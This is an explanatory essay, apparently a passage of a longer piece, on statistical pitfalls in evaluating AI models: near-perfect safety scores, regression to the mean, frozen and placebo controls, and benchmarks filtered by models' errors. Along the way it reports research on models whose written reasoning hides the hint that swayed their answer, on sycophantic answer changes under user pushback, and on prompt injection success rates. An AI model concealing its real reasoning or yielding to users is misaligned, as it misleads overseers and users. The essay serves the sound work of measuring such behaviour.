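Anthropic's cards also give more direct evidence about one intervention, the system prompt, which is a standing set of instructions that precedes every conversation on claude.ai. The company tests its models through the service that developers use, with no added instructions, and again as they appear on claude.ai, with the system prompt. Fable 5.1 always uses extended thinking, so for this model the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the system prompt.

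Anthropic reports that, on child safety, the system prompt raised Fable 5.1's harmless response rate on single requests from 99.90% to 99.98%. In longer conversations, where another model plays a user who gradually pushes towards something harmful, the share handled properly throughout rose from 84% to 100%.

The first test could have shown a gain of at most 0.10 points, and the measured gain of 0.08 points is within the margin of error. The second test shows a gain of 16 points. An evaluator who looked only at single requests might decide that the system prompt was unnecessary for child safety.

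That difference does not prove that the system prompt works better in long conversations. A rise from 99.90% to 99.98% multiplies the odds of a proper response by about five. The same fivefold increase in odds would raise a starting rate of 84% to about 96%, which is most of the larger gain. This estimate is rough because the single-request rates are so close to 100% that a few more or fewer failures would greatly change the multiplier.

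Without the same system prompt, Fable 5.1 refused none of the benign requests in the general test, so no intervention could have improved its refusal rate on them. With the prompt, it refused 0.34%. In the same test, the prompt reduced failures on harmful requests from 5.33% to 0.47%. A complete account of the prompt should include both results, and the balance between them depends on how many harmful and benign requests the model receives.

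In tests on elections, a perfect score concealed a remaining problem. Claude Opus 5 declined all 300 harmful requests that Anthropic gave it, which were based on patterns in real use. Anthropic then ran 12 scenarios ten times each, with a simulated user who escalated step by step towards goals such as cloning a politician's voice. The model behaved properly throughout only 91% of these 120 conversations and failed in about 11.

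The longer conversations also leave open the possibility that the system prompt has a small harmful effect. Claude Sonnet 5's rate of proper behaviour in them was 91% without the prompt and 87% with it. Each figure has a margin of error of 4 points, so the drop may be chance. In the single requests, the model declined all 300 harmful ones with and without the prompt, which on its own would look like good evidence that the prompt does no harm in this area.

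Scores in the middle of the scale can still be too imprecise to compare models. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 behaved properly 58% of the time and the older Opus 4.7 44% of the time. Each figure had a margin of error of 14 points, so the gap between them could be noise. The corresponding test of single requests had margins of about a quarter of a point, but both models scored above 99%, which left less than a point for either to improve.

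Newer models are already nearing the ceiling on the longer tests. Anthropic (2026) reported in October that the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 behaved properly in 99% of election conversations without the system prompt, up from 93% for Haiku 4.5. An intervention that made Haiku 5.5 safer could raise its score on this test by at most one percentage point.

### No failures in 300 requests

When a model passes every item, the failure rate in the test is zero, but the true rate need not be. If the true rate is *f* and the *n* trials are independent, then

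chance of seeing no failures = (1 − *f*)^*n*

With 300 trials and a true failure rate of 1%, this chance is about 5%. Statisticians usually treat rates that would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time as ruled out. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for *f* gives a useful approximation:

highest failure rate not ruled out ≈ 3/*n*

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
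|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

A perfect score on 300 election requests is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million similar requests, but also with a rate of one in a million. Two models with perfect scores could therefore have failure rates that differ by a factor of thousands, and this test would not show the difference.

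The bound applies only to requests like those in the test. Running the same 300 prompts ten times each gives 3,000 responses but does not justify the 0.1% bound for new requests. Many prompts are settled, so most of the repeats only confirm what the first run showed. Repeating prompts also does not test kinds of requests that the evaluators did not think of.

An evaluator can sometimes move a result off the floor by changing what counts as a failure. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email telling it to forward the user's private messages. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan and two government institutes, Anthropic reports that an attacker had an 83.2% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts against Haiku 4.5, compared with 7.1% against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% against the larger Opus 5.5.

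If the attempts were independent, a 7.1% success rate within 15 attempts would mean about 0.5% per attempt, and 1.0% would mean about 0.07%. The two newer models would then differ by less than half a point per attempt, compared with 6 points over 15 attempts. The larger difference is easier to detect and closer to what a persistent attacker would experience. The per-attempt figures are only illustrative, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others and so the attempts are not independent.

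A floor hides damage rather than progress, because a model that already scores near the bottom has little room to get worse. Xu and colleagues' baseline model, for example, could solve only eight of 60 competition problems.

### Training on cases that resemble the test

A failure rate can also fall because training covered cases similar to those in the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared several kinds of safety training on older Claude models. Training on cases like those in one test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits of the model's behaviour. Teaching a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a rather different task, reduced the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero.

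An evaluator cannot tell from the test score alone whether a model has learned a general way of behaving or how to handle a particular kind of scenario, because both lower the failure rate. Once both kinds of learning reach the floor, the evaluator also cannot tell which had the stronger effect. For example, two training methods might each leave no failures on 300 test items, while a separate audit finds that one model misbehaves in 10% of scenarios and the other in 2%. The test result is accurate for both models, but an evaluator could not use it to choose between them.

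A larger test of the same kind would estimate the failure rate on familiar scenarios more precisely but would still not measure it on unfamiliar ones. The audit needs scenarios that differ from the training cases and on which the baseline model still fails often enough for an improvement to show.

### A judge who is already right

Ceilings also affect research on how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do. One proposed method is *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less knowledgeable judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides who is right. Researchers can test it by comparing the judge's accuracy after a debate with the same judge's accuracy without one. If the judge is already right on nearly every question without a debate, accuracy has little room to improve.

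For example, suppose that debate corrects 60% of the judge's wrong answers but talks the judge out of 2% of the right ones. On 1,000 questions, the result depends on how many the judge would have answered correctly alone:

| Right without debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 10 | +29 points |
| 950 | 30 | 19 | +1.1 points |
| 980 | 12 | about 20 | −0.8 points |

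Nothing about the debates differs between the rows, yet three research teams with these judges could report that debate is very effective, nearly useless or slightly harmful. If *a* is the judge's accuracy alone, the change is

change in accuracy = 0.6(1 − *a*) − 0.02*a*

which is zero when *a* is about 96.8%. Above that point, the few right answers that the judge abandons outnumber the wrong ones that debate corrects.

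Real debates would not have such constant effects. A very accurate judge's remaining mistakes are probably on difficult questions, and debate may correct fewer than 60% of those mistakes. A judge with no knowledge of the subject may also be easier to mislead.

Testing only the questions that the judge answers wrongly would remove the ceiling but create a new bias. Debate can only help on those questions, so the test would count the 60% of wrong answers that debate corrects but miss the right answers that it spoils. Accuracy could move either way on questions where a judge splits evenly over repeated attempts, but a team that tested only those would not learn how often debate misleads a judge who would otherwise have been confidently right. If supervisors will mostly judge easy questions, the 2% that debate spoils could matter more than the 60% that it corrects.

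## Why does an unchanged model seem to improve on questions it failed?

A test made up only of questions that a model got wrong is also flawed because the unchanged model will get some of them right next time. Some of the original failures were bad luck, so the score regresses to the mean, as mentioned earlier.

Suppose a test has 1,000 items. The model's true solve rate is 95% on 600 of them, 50% on 200 and 5% on the other 200. An evaluator runs the same model on the full test twice.

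| True solve rate | Items | Failed first run | Failed, then solved | Passed first run | Passed, then failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 30 | 28.5 | 570 | 28.5 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 5% | 200 | 190 | 9.5 | 10 | 9.5 |
| All | 1,000 | 320 | 88 | 680 | 88 |

The model's score rises from 0% to 27.5% on the 320 items it failed and falls from 100% to about 87% on the 680 it passed. Its score on the whole test is 68% both times.

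An evaluator who tests a technique only on the 320 failures will credit it with this gain. An instruction with no effect would seem to fix more than a quarter of them. An instruction that lowered the model's success rate on them to 20% would still look like an improvement, because the evaluator would compare 20% with 0% instead of with the unchanged model's 27.5%.

For any mix of items with solve rates *p*,

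false gain = average of *p*(1 − *p*) / average of (1 − *p*)

The numerator is the chance that an item fails and then passes, and the denominator is the chance that it fails. If the model always solves some items and never solves the rest, the false gain is zero. If it solves every item 68% of the time, the false gain is 68 points. Keeping only items that failed several times reduces the false gain but doesn't eliminate it. In the example, the model still solves about 15% of items that failed twice and 8% of items that failed four times.

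Selecting for indecision causes a much smaller false gain. Suppose the evaluator samples each of the 1,000 items eight times and keeps those with a solve rate between 25% and 75%. The kept items will include about 186 of the undecided items, 34 of the easy ones and 11 of the hard ones. Their average solve rate is about 52% in the eight selection samples and 54% in new ones. Some items got in through bad luck and others through good luck, so most of the error cancels.

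Xu and colleagues' band of mathematics problems behaved similarly. Its average solve rate was 52.2% in the eight samples they used to select it and 55.2% in the 128 samples they drew afterwards. If they had kept the selection samples as the baseline, they would have credited the self-training method STaR with a gain of 8.4 points instead of 5.6.

### A model that nobody trained

In their study of self-training, Xu and colleagues relied mainly on a *frozen control*, which means they ran the unchanged baseline model again through the same evaluation as the trained models. Any gain or loss it shows must come from the measurement.

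The experiment first recorded one answer per problem at temperature zero, as is common practice. Between two evaluations of the frozen model on 200 standard problems, 6 answers went from wrong to right and 9 from right to wrong. Without a control, a study could have attributed these changes to training and reported three abilities lost for every two gained. On the band of 1,163 problems, 220 verdicts changed.

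Even at temperature zero, a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. The company running the model processes many requests together, and the makeup of each batch slightly affects how the computer rounds its arithmetic. When two words are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too. In one geometry problem, two answers were identical for 1,523 characters, then one reached the correct total of 180 degrees and the other reached 120. Sending the requests one at a time instead of 64 at once cut the changed verdicts from 16 to 4 in 200, so batching was the main cause but not the only one.

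Solve rates based on 128 samples were far steadier. Xu and colleagues counted a problem as solved at the start if its rate was at least 50%, and as lost only if the rate later fell below about 41%. An unsolved problem had to reach about 59% to count as gained. Of 1,163 problems, the frozen model gained 4 and lost 5 by this rule.

### Problems the model had never solved

Researchers disagree about whether self-training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it can already do. One way to look for new abilities is to take the problems that the baseline model never solved in a fixed number of samples and count how many the trained model solves at least once.

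Xu and colleagues applied this rule to the frozen model by evaluating it twice on 60 competition problems, with 128 samples per problem each time. The model never solved 25 of the problems in the first evaluation, but it solved 7 of those 25 in the second. It therefore appeared to have learned to solve 28% of the problems it had first failed, even though it had not changed.

Each of the seven gains was a single correct answer in 128 samples. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will get no correct answers in that many samples about 28% of the time, so some problems will go from no correct answers to one by chance. On one of the seven, a probability question, the model usually divided by 32,767 instead of 32,768, and in one sample it avoided the mistake. After training on solutions from a stronger model, it solved the same problem 49 times in 128, but under the rule each result counts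 equally as one new ability.

The 28% came from a single comparison. Xu and colleagues evaluated the untrained model at the start of each training run, which gave them eleven evaluations and 110 ways to pair one as "before" with another as "after". The false rate averaged 17.6% across these pairs and ranged from zero to 36.4%. STaR scored 32.0%. A second self-training method, which trains the model on the answers that most of its own attempts agree on, scored 36.4%, 16.7% and 19.2% in three runs. All four results are within the range for the untrained model. Only training on the stronger model's solutions, known as *distillation*, scored clearly higher, at 54.5% to 66.7%.

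An obvious remedy is to require more than one correct answer:

| Correct answers required in 128 | False rate in the original comparison | Average false rate over 110 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 17.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 0% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0% | 0.3% |

Requiring two correct answers removes all the false gains in the original comparison, but some remain in the other pairs. Under this rule, one version of majority-vote training scored 4.8%, less than the unchanged model's average. Requiring five correct answers nearly eliminates the false gains but can also discard small real ones. The right number depends on the problems and on how many samples the evaluator draws.

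Xu and colleagues dropped the threshold instead. They pooled the eleven baseline evaluations, which gave 1,408 samples per problem. For each problem, they used Fisher's exact test to calculate how likely the trained model's result would be if its solve rate had not risen, and corrected for testing 60 problems. To check the method, they held out each baseline evaluation in turn and treated it as the trained model's. The test found no improvement in any of the eleven trials, but with only 660 tests in total, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 0.5% per test.

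Pooling also makes the test more sensitive. If the pooled baseline contains no correct answers to a problem, two correct answers in 128 are enough to show an improvement, whereas seven would be needed with a baseline of only 128 samples.

With this test, distillation improved 33 to 37 of the 60 problems per run. Majority-vote training improved 19 in one run and 4 in each of the others, and STaR improved 11. The contrast was sharper on the 22 problems that the baseline had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts, where distillation improved 8 to 11 per run and the two self-training methods improved at most 2. On the ten problems that the baseline never solved, distillation's lead over majority-vote training was not significant. The results support the view that self-training mostly strengthens existing abilities, but they don't settle whether it can create new ones.

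Estimating the false rate itself takes more than a few repeated evaluations. When Xu and colleagues used only four of their eleven evaluations, the estimate for the two-answer rule ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four they used. They needed nine evaluations to stay within 2 percentage points of the final figure.

### Abilities that self-training destroyed

The frozen control also showed that some of the losses were real. These results come from the band of 1,163 problems, where the 128 new samples served as the baseline, so luck in the eight selection samples could not create a gain or a loss. Its only effect was to leave fewer problems than intended near the middle, which made the test less sensitive.

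| Model | Problems gained | Problems lost | Average solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 149 | 106 | 55.0% to 60.6% |
| Majority-vote training | 145 | 88 | 55.0% to 59.0% |
| Frozen control, typical result | 10 | 8 | no training |

Xu and colleagues evaluated each trained model four times, once at the start and once after each of three rounds of training, so they built the control from four evaluations too. A control with only two would have put the noise floor at 5 losses instead of 8, because each extra evaluation is another chance for a problem to be counted as a loss.

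Both methods lost more than ten times as many problems as the control, even though their average scores rose. Many of the losses were large. In twenty comparisons of the frozen model with itself, no problem's solve rate changed by more than 23.4 points. The loss was larger than that for 58 of the 106 problems lost with STaR and 60 of the 88 lost with majority-vote training.

One lost problem is to find the number of ones minus the number of zeros in 199 written in binary. The model solved it in 104 of 128 samples before majority-vote training and in 8 afterward. In the wrong answer that Xu and colleagues reproduce, the trained model correctly converts 199 to 11000111 but counts six ones instead of five.

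### False changes that a frozen control misses

A frozen control measures how much results vary from testing but not from training. Training depends on a *random seed*, a number that fixes chance elements such as the model's initial adjustments and the order of the examples. Xu and colleagues trained each method with three seeds and compared the results on the same 175 problems from the band.

| Seed | STaR: problems lost per problem gained | Majority vote: problems lost per problem gained |
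|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 1.33 |

With seed 0 alone, majority-vote training appears less destructive than STaR. With either of the other two seeds, its losses outweigh its gains and the average solve rate falls. Taking more samples per problem would not have revealed this, because it measures one trained model more precisely without showing what a different seed would have produced. Xu and colleagues recommend at least three seeds.

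Distillation produced another kind of false loss. After it, the model appeared to lose the ability to solve 177 problems in the band, more than after either self-training method. But the model had also picked up its teacher's long-winded style, and the share of answers cut off by the length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3% after one round. The grader counted these unfinished answers as wrong. Among finished answers, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5%, although this probably overstates the improvement, since the model is more likely to finish its answers to easier problems. The frozen-model control did not reveal the length problem because the frozen model's answers did not grow longer.

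A small safety test also produced a false alarm. On ten harmful requests, the refusal rate fell by 10 points after STaR training, which would fit earlier reports that further training erodes safety. Xu and colleagues then wrote a 50-request test and ran it three times on the same stored models. For majority-vote training, the refusal rate changed by −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. The 11.5-point drop was statistically significant, and a team that had run the test only once could have published it. Xu and colleagues conclude only that any real change was smaller than about 11 points.

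An evaluator can also check the statistical rule for detecting a change by running it on unchanged data. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes such a check for a system that screens new versions of an AI agent. A standard test on individual conversation turns raised at least one false alarm in 98% of trials. The test treated every turn as independent evidence, but turns from the same user resemble one another, so a few heavy users could shift the result.

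### Placebo interventions

At temperature zero, a frozen control can understate regression to the mean because the unchanged model will repeat most of its earlier failures word for word. Almost any change to the prompt, useful or not, leads the model to a different response and so gives it another chance to answer correctly. A *placebo intervention*, such as the neutral sentence or the random steering vector described earlier, disturbs the model in a similar way but leaves out the part that is supposed to help.

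In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) used a placebo to test whether Google's PaLM 2 could repair its own reasoning. They used mostly human annotators to mark the first mistake in each of the model's step-by-step solutions. The model then rewrote that step and continued. In the placebo condition, it restarted from a randomly chosen step. The table shows the share of originally wrong answers that became right.

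| Task | Restart at the mistake | Restart at a random step |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% |

The placebo produced between 29% and 59% of the full gain. Knowing where the mistake was did help, but on most tasks its effect would have looked roughly twice as large without the placebo for comparison. A random step is sometimes the right one, especially in a short solution, so subtracting the placebo's gain somewhat understates the value of knowing the location.

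Tyen and colleagues also applied both treatments to answers that had been right. Restarting at a random step made 7% to 16% of them wrong, depending on the task. Even restarting at a marked mistake made some of them wrong, since a solution can contain a mistake and still end in the right answer. On the shuffled-objects task, they calculate that the method would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower it from 99% to 92.8%.

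An evaluator could rerun the model three times on the 320 failures in the worked example: with no change, with an irrelevant instruction, and with the instruction under test. If the scores were 27.5%, 30% and 45%, the best estimate of the instruction's own effect would be 15 points (45 minus 30), not 45.

### Did the hint change the answer?

The same problem affects a common safety experiment. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people who supervise them want to know whether that text reveals what influenced the answer. Researchers ask a question, then ask it again with a hint such as "I think the answer is B". If the answer switches to B and the reasoning never mentions the hint, they count the reasoning as unfaithful, which is valid only if the hint caused the switch. Chen, Benton and colleagues used hints in this way in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say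 What They Think* (2025) and found that models often did not mention them.

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, checked how stable such switches are. They gave two small models mathematics problems that the models had previously answered wrongly, this time with a hint giving the correct answer. They kept the cases where the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint, 185 for Llama-3.1-8B and 70 for Qwen-2.5-7B. When they reran these problems without the hint, Llama solved 59% of its problems in a single run. Llama failed only 47 of its 185 problems in both of two further runs, and Qwen failed only 20 of its 70.

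These figures are about what chance alone could produce. In the worked example, 88 items failed and then passed without a hint. The model would solve about 60% of those 88 on a third run, and about 24% would fail both a third and a fourth, compared with 25% of Llama's. The close match depends on the mix of items in the example. The hint may have had an effect, but a count of switches cannot establish that. Establishing it would require rerunning all the failed problems without a hint and comparing the share solved with the share solved with one.

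Angdembay and colleagues accept this limit and say that their label describes a pair of samples, not a problem that the model could not solve. They also repeated their main analysis on Llama's 47 stubborn problems, using a detector that reads the model's internal activity to pick out reasoning that people had judged unfaithful. The detector did almost as well as when they trained it on all 185. This is some evidence against pure noise, although the result on the smaller set was not statistically significant.

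One inexpensive correction uses switches to answers that nobody suggested. *Check My Work?* (2025), a study of models that help students, counts these separately from switches to the student's suggestion. If a question has *n* options and random changes are equally likely to land on any of them, then

switches caused by the hint ≈ switches to the hinted option − switches to other options / (*n* − 2)

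Suppose a question has four options, 12% of answers switch to the hinted one, and a total of 6% switch to the other two. Chance then accounts for about 3% on each option, so the hint caused about 9% of answers to switch. This correction is too small when the hinted option was already the model's second choice. It would fail badly in the experiment with Llama and Qwen, where the hint was the correct answer, because a model that often solves the problem will return to that answer without the hint.

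Measuring the rates directly avoids that assumption. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports an experiment that inserted hints into a model's reasoning and generated 100 answers to each question with the hint and 100 without. The effect is the difference between the two sets in the share of answers that included a particular item. With a plausible hint, that share fell for R1 by a median of 60 percentage points over 46 questions, far more than sampling noise could explain.

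When a user disputes an answer that the model has already given, the control has to include that answer. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed such conversations with eleven recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model judged whether the behaviour in a short story was wrong, a user pushed back, and the model answered again. For the matched control, Huang and Zhang deleted the user's objection and left everything else the same. They measured the objection's effect as the difference between the rates of changed answers with and without it.

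The control matters most when the original answer was unusual for the model. If a model calls an action acceptable in 18 of 21 samples, and the conversation starts from one of the other three, the model may return to "acceptable" whatever the user says. Huang and Zhang found that most models did so almost regardless of how the user's reply was worded. If we measured only how often answers changed, we would count this as giving in to the user.

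The background rate had to be measured because a calculated rate would have been too high. If the second answer did not depend on the first, this model would abandon the unusual answer 18 times in 21, or 86% of the time. But in the moral stories, models stuck to the answer already in the conversation far more often than this calculation predicts, so subtracting the calculated rate would have removed much of the real effect along with the noise.

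Undecided cases still moved most after the correction. When a user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, the effect was about 40 points larger on stories where at least 4 of the model's 21 initial answers disagreed with the majority than on stories where all 21 agreed. Random switching therefore cannot explain the gap, though a constant push in log-odds might explain part of it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) makes the related argument that comparing models by their rate of changed answers mixes how far a claim moves each model with how firmly the model held its answer, and that training after the initial text training mainly changes the firmness.

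Even on settled stories, where all 21 of its initial answers had agreed, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 17.5 percentage points more often with the objection than without it. These stories made up most of the test and contributed about half of the total effect in the three models that the stated opinion swayed most.

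## Is a test built from models' errors fair to every model?

Rerunning the baseline model gives a fair starting point for judging an intervention on that model's own failures, but it does not help when an evaluator uses those failures to compare different models. Suppose a team collects 500 requests that model A handled badly and gives them to both A and a rival, B. If B does better, it may be the better model, or the team may simply not have looked for B's mistakes. A modified version of A has much the same disadvantage as A, because it probably shares many of A's weaknesses.

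### From errors to test items

Some tests start from a large set of existing items and use one model to remove the easy ones. AFLite, a method from 2020, works in rounds:

1. Train a language model briefly on the task and record its internal activity on every item as a list of numbers.
2. Train a simple classifier on a random part of the items to predict the right answer from those numbers, and let it predict the answers to the rest. Repeat this with many random splits.
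3. Remove the items that more than a set share of the classifiers got right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the remaining items until a round removes only a few.

The items left at the end are those whose answers are hard to predict from that particular model's internal activity.

In another method, people write new items intended to make a model fail. ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, used this method. Paid writers composed examples, saw at once whether a model labelled them correctly, and had an incentive to find ones it got wrong. The model was BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the next two, and before each new round the developers trained it on the examples from earlier rounds.

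A *panel filter* keeps or drops each item based on how many models in a group answer it correctly. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) studies two benchmarks built this way. MMLU-Pro, the ten-option exam that Cacioli used, excludes questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly, and the remaining questions were then reviewed. BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of programming tasks, requires, among other criteria, that fewer than half of a panel of models solved the task.

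### Different filters, different rankings

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used each of 18 language models as an AFLite filter and ranked all 18 on each filtered test. They used four sets of questions, two about whether one statement follows from another and two about common sense.

Stronger filters generally produced harder tests for every model. On MNLI, one of the sets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45% (guessing among the three labels would give about 33%).

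The ranking of the models also depended on which one had done the filtering. This may be less serious than it sounds, because when a filter pushes all 18 models' scores to between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can move a model several places. Phang and colleagues accept this as one explanation, but whatever the cause, a ranking that luck can rearrange is not much use for choosing a model.

When a model took a test filtered with its own base model, it fell several places in the ranking, except for the weakest models, which were already at the bottom. No model rose, and luck doesn't explain the drop. The researchers had trained the versions they ranked separately from the versions they filtered with, so the two shared only a common origin, as a baseline model and a fine-tuned copy do.

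Tests that people wrote to fool a model gave a similar result. On the ANLI rounds written to fool RoBERTa-Large, a version of that model trained on other data scored markedly below chance, so its score mostly reflects how the writers chose the examples.

All 18 models are now old and had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, so these effects may be larger or smaller in current systems.

### Why a model's own vote cannot help it

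Part of the handicap from panel filters follows from arithmetic. Suppose a panel of four models, A, B, C and D, keeps an item only if fewer than half of them (at most one) solve it. A's result then affects whether an item is kept only when exactly one of the other three solves it.

| How many of B, C and D solve the item | If A solves it | If A fails it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Kept | Kept |
| One | Removed | Kept |
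| Two or three | Removed | Removed |

Suppose that none of the other three models solves any item in a set of 100, and that A solves 10 of them. Exactly one of the three solves each item in a second set of 100, and A solves 40 of those. The panel keeps the whole first set and the 60 items from the second that A failed, so A scores 10 out of 160, or about 6%.

Suppose an outside model, E, replaces A on the panel. E also solves 40 of the second 100 items, but not the same 40. The panel again keeps 60 of the second 100, and A happens to solve 24 of these. A now scores 34 out of 160, or about 21%. A's answers are identical in both cases, so being on the panel lowered its score by 15 percentage points.

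The size of the loss depends on the numbers, but the direction doesn't. Compared with E's vote, A's vote can only add items that A fails and remove items that A solves. If it adds *x* items and removes *y*, the test built with A's vote has *N* items, and A would score *s* on the test built with E's vote, then

own-vote penalty = (*xs* + *y*(1 − *s*)) / *N*

which is never negative. In the example, *x* and *y* are both 24, *N* is 160 and the penalty is 15 points.

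Li measured the penalty by drawing random panels from stored results of existing models. On BigCodeBench, panel members lost 4.07 points on an eight-model panel and 0.39 on a 96-model panel. On MMLU, under MMLU-Pro's rule, they lost 6.48 points with eight models and 1.03 with 64. The penalty is smaller on large panels because one vote rarely changes the outcome. On BigCodeBench, it was roughly 35 points divided by the number of members.

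The proof applies only when the evaluator scores the same answers that were used as votes. If A answers again, some of its failures will turn into successes by regression to the mean. Li's data allow a partial check of how much of the penalty remains, because BigCodeBench presents each task in two formats, a detailed description of the code to write and a short instruction. When eight models' answers to the detailed format were used as votes, the models lost 4.05 points on those answers and 1.24 points on their answers to the short format. Across panel sizes, about a third of the penalty carried over to the other format, presumably because of lasting weaknesses in the models. The rest could come from luck or from the format, which can't be separated with only one stored run per model and format.

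The test can also put a model that never voted at a disadvantage if other models from its family did vote. Li compared panels on which one family, such as Qwen or Mistral, held four of eight seats with panels on which it held one. Members of the family that had no vote scored 0.66 points lower on the test from the concentrated panel, relative to similar models from unaffected families. Li detected the effect in six of seven families. It is smaller than the one-point difference Li had decided in advance to call material, but less than a point can easily decide which of two interventions scores higher.

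An evaluator can avoid the own-vote penalty by choosing items with one group of models and scoring another. A larger panel also reduces the penalty. On MMLU, however, Li found that the penalty shrank more slowly when it included votes from the member's whole model family, because larger random panels contained more models from that family.

### When the order of models changed

These penalties are averages over artificial panels, but a real panel was used to filter MMLU-Pro, a widely used test. Its makers kept 6,580 of the 14,042 questions in the original MMLU, and Li compared how models ranked on the kept questions and on the full set. The panel's votes aren't public, so outsiders can't tell which questions the panel removed and which were removed in the later review. Any effect can therefore be attributed only to the two steps together.

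Five of the eight voting models had stored results. On the retained questions, they scored an average of 1.68 points lower than other systems with similar accuracy on the full set. Llama-2-13b scored 5.4 points lower than its peers, while Yi-6B scored about a point higher. The arithmetic above does not rule out a gain like Yi-6B's, because the stored answers were not the ones used in the vote.

Li then compared every pair among these five models and 70 systems not derived from any of the eight, 2,775 pairs in total. In 261 pairs, the model that was ahead on the full set was behind on the retained questions. Random selections of the same number of questions, with the same mix of subjects, changed the order of only 16 to 39 pairs.

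Most of the changes in order came from weak models. Of the 70 unrelated systems, 31 had scored below 40% on the full MMLU. On the retained questions they scored between 24% and 27%, where guessing gives 25%, so their ranking was close to random. Among the 35 systems that scored at least 30% on the retained questions, the order changed in 7 of 595 pairs, within the 1 to 8 expected from random selection. Li chose the 30% cutoff after seeing the results, which weakens the finding a little.

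None of the 261 changes was large enough for Li to establish it as a real reversal. After adding 79 systems derived from the voting models, Li established 36 reversals. In every one, the system that fell behind was a descendant of Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b. Four of the eight votes came from the Llama 2 family.

Difficulty alone doesn't explain this. Li also drew random selections that matched the retained questions in subject, estimated difficulty and the letter of the correct answer. Among 770 pairs of a Llama-2-7b descendant and an unrelated system, the order changed in 315 on the retained questions but in only 34 to 44 on the matched selections. The matched questions were still slightly easier, and Li treats this analysis as exploratory. Even so, an evaluator who fine-tuned Llama 2 and compared the result with another model on MMLU-Pro could have underrated the fine-tuned model.

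Results for programming tests are more reassuring. SWE-bench, which asks models to fix problems in real software projects, has two popular smaller versions. SWE-bench Lite keeps 300 of the 2,294 tasks, and SWE-bench Verified keeps 500 of the 1,699 that people had annotated. Li compared 276 pairs of systems on each. The order changed in four pairs on Lite and two on Verified, which is no more than random subsets would produce. Li could not show that any of these changes was a real reversal.

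But neither of these subsets was built from models' errors. Lite covers only certain kinds of task, and human reviewers removed faulty tasks to make Verified. BigCodeBench-Hard is more relevant because its selection of 148 tasks from 1,140 did use models' results. The order changed in 935 of 11,628 pairs of models, compared with 615 to 975 for random subsets of the same size, again with no established reversals. With only 148 tasks, many close comparisons would be unstable under any selection, so this is evidence against a large distortion but not against a small one.

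### Wrong answer keys

When a question's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail. A filter that keeps the questions a model appears to fail therefore collects questions with wrong keys along with questions the model got wrong.

A test built from the questions a model fails also includes questions with wrong answer keys, and their share grows as the model improves. Suppose 300 of 10,000 questions have a wrong key, and a model answers 90% of the other 9,700 correctly. It fails 970 of those, and it is also marked wrong on all 300 faulty questions unless it happens to repeat the error in the key. Faulty questions then rise from 3% of the original set to 24% of the hard subset. A better model that answers 98% of the sound questions correctly would fail only 194 of them, so the 300 faulty questions would make up 61% of its subset.

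These faulty items also distort tests of interventions. If a quarter of the items have wrong answer keys, a perfect model scores only 75%, and an intervention that raises accuracy by 20 points on the sound items appears to raise it by 15. The effect also differs between models, because one that shares the question writer's misconception will gain points that a more knowledgeable model loses.

In two of the datasets that Phang and colleagues filtered, five people had labelled each question, and at least three had agreed on the label. The stronger the filter, the less the annotators agreed on the questions that remained. The disputed questions could be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the researchers could not tell which.

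Agreement among models can help separate faulty questions from difficult ones. *From Small to Large* (2026) lists 107 medical questions that all twelve of its models got wrong. On each of the three it reproduces, all the models chose the same answer, which differed from the answer key. One question depends on a missing figure, and in another the text of the supposedly correct option is garbled. In the third, the models all chose to assess the patient and call for help first, but the keyed answer is to check the pulse. No independent clinician has judged these questions, so they are only suspected of being faulty.

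*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) ran such a check by flagging every multiple-choice statistics question that at most one model had answered correctly and comparing the flagged questions with the original exam materials. Two of the 73 answer keys were wrong, and the rest of the flagged questions were hard or lacked something the models needed, such as an image. A person still has to check the flagged questions, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

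### Humanity's Last Exam

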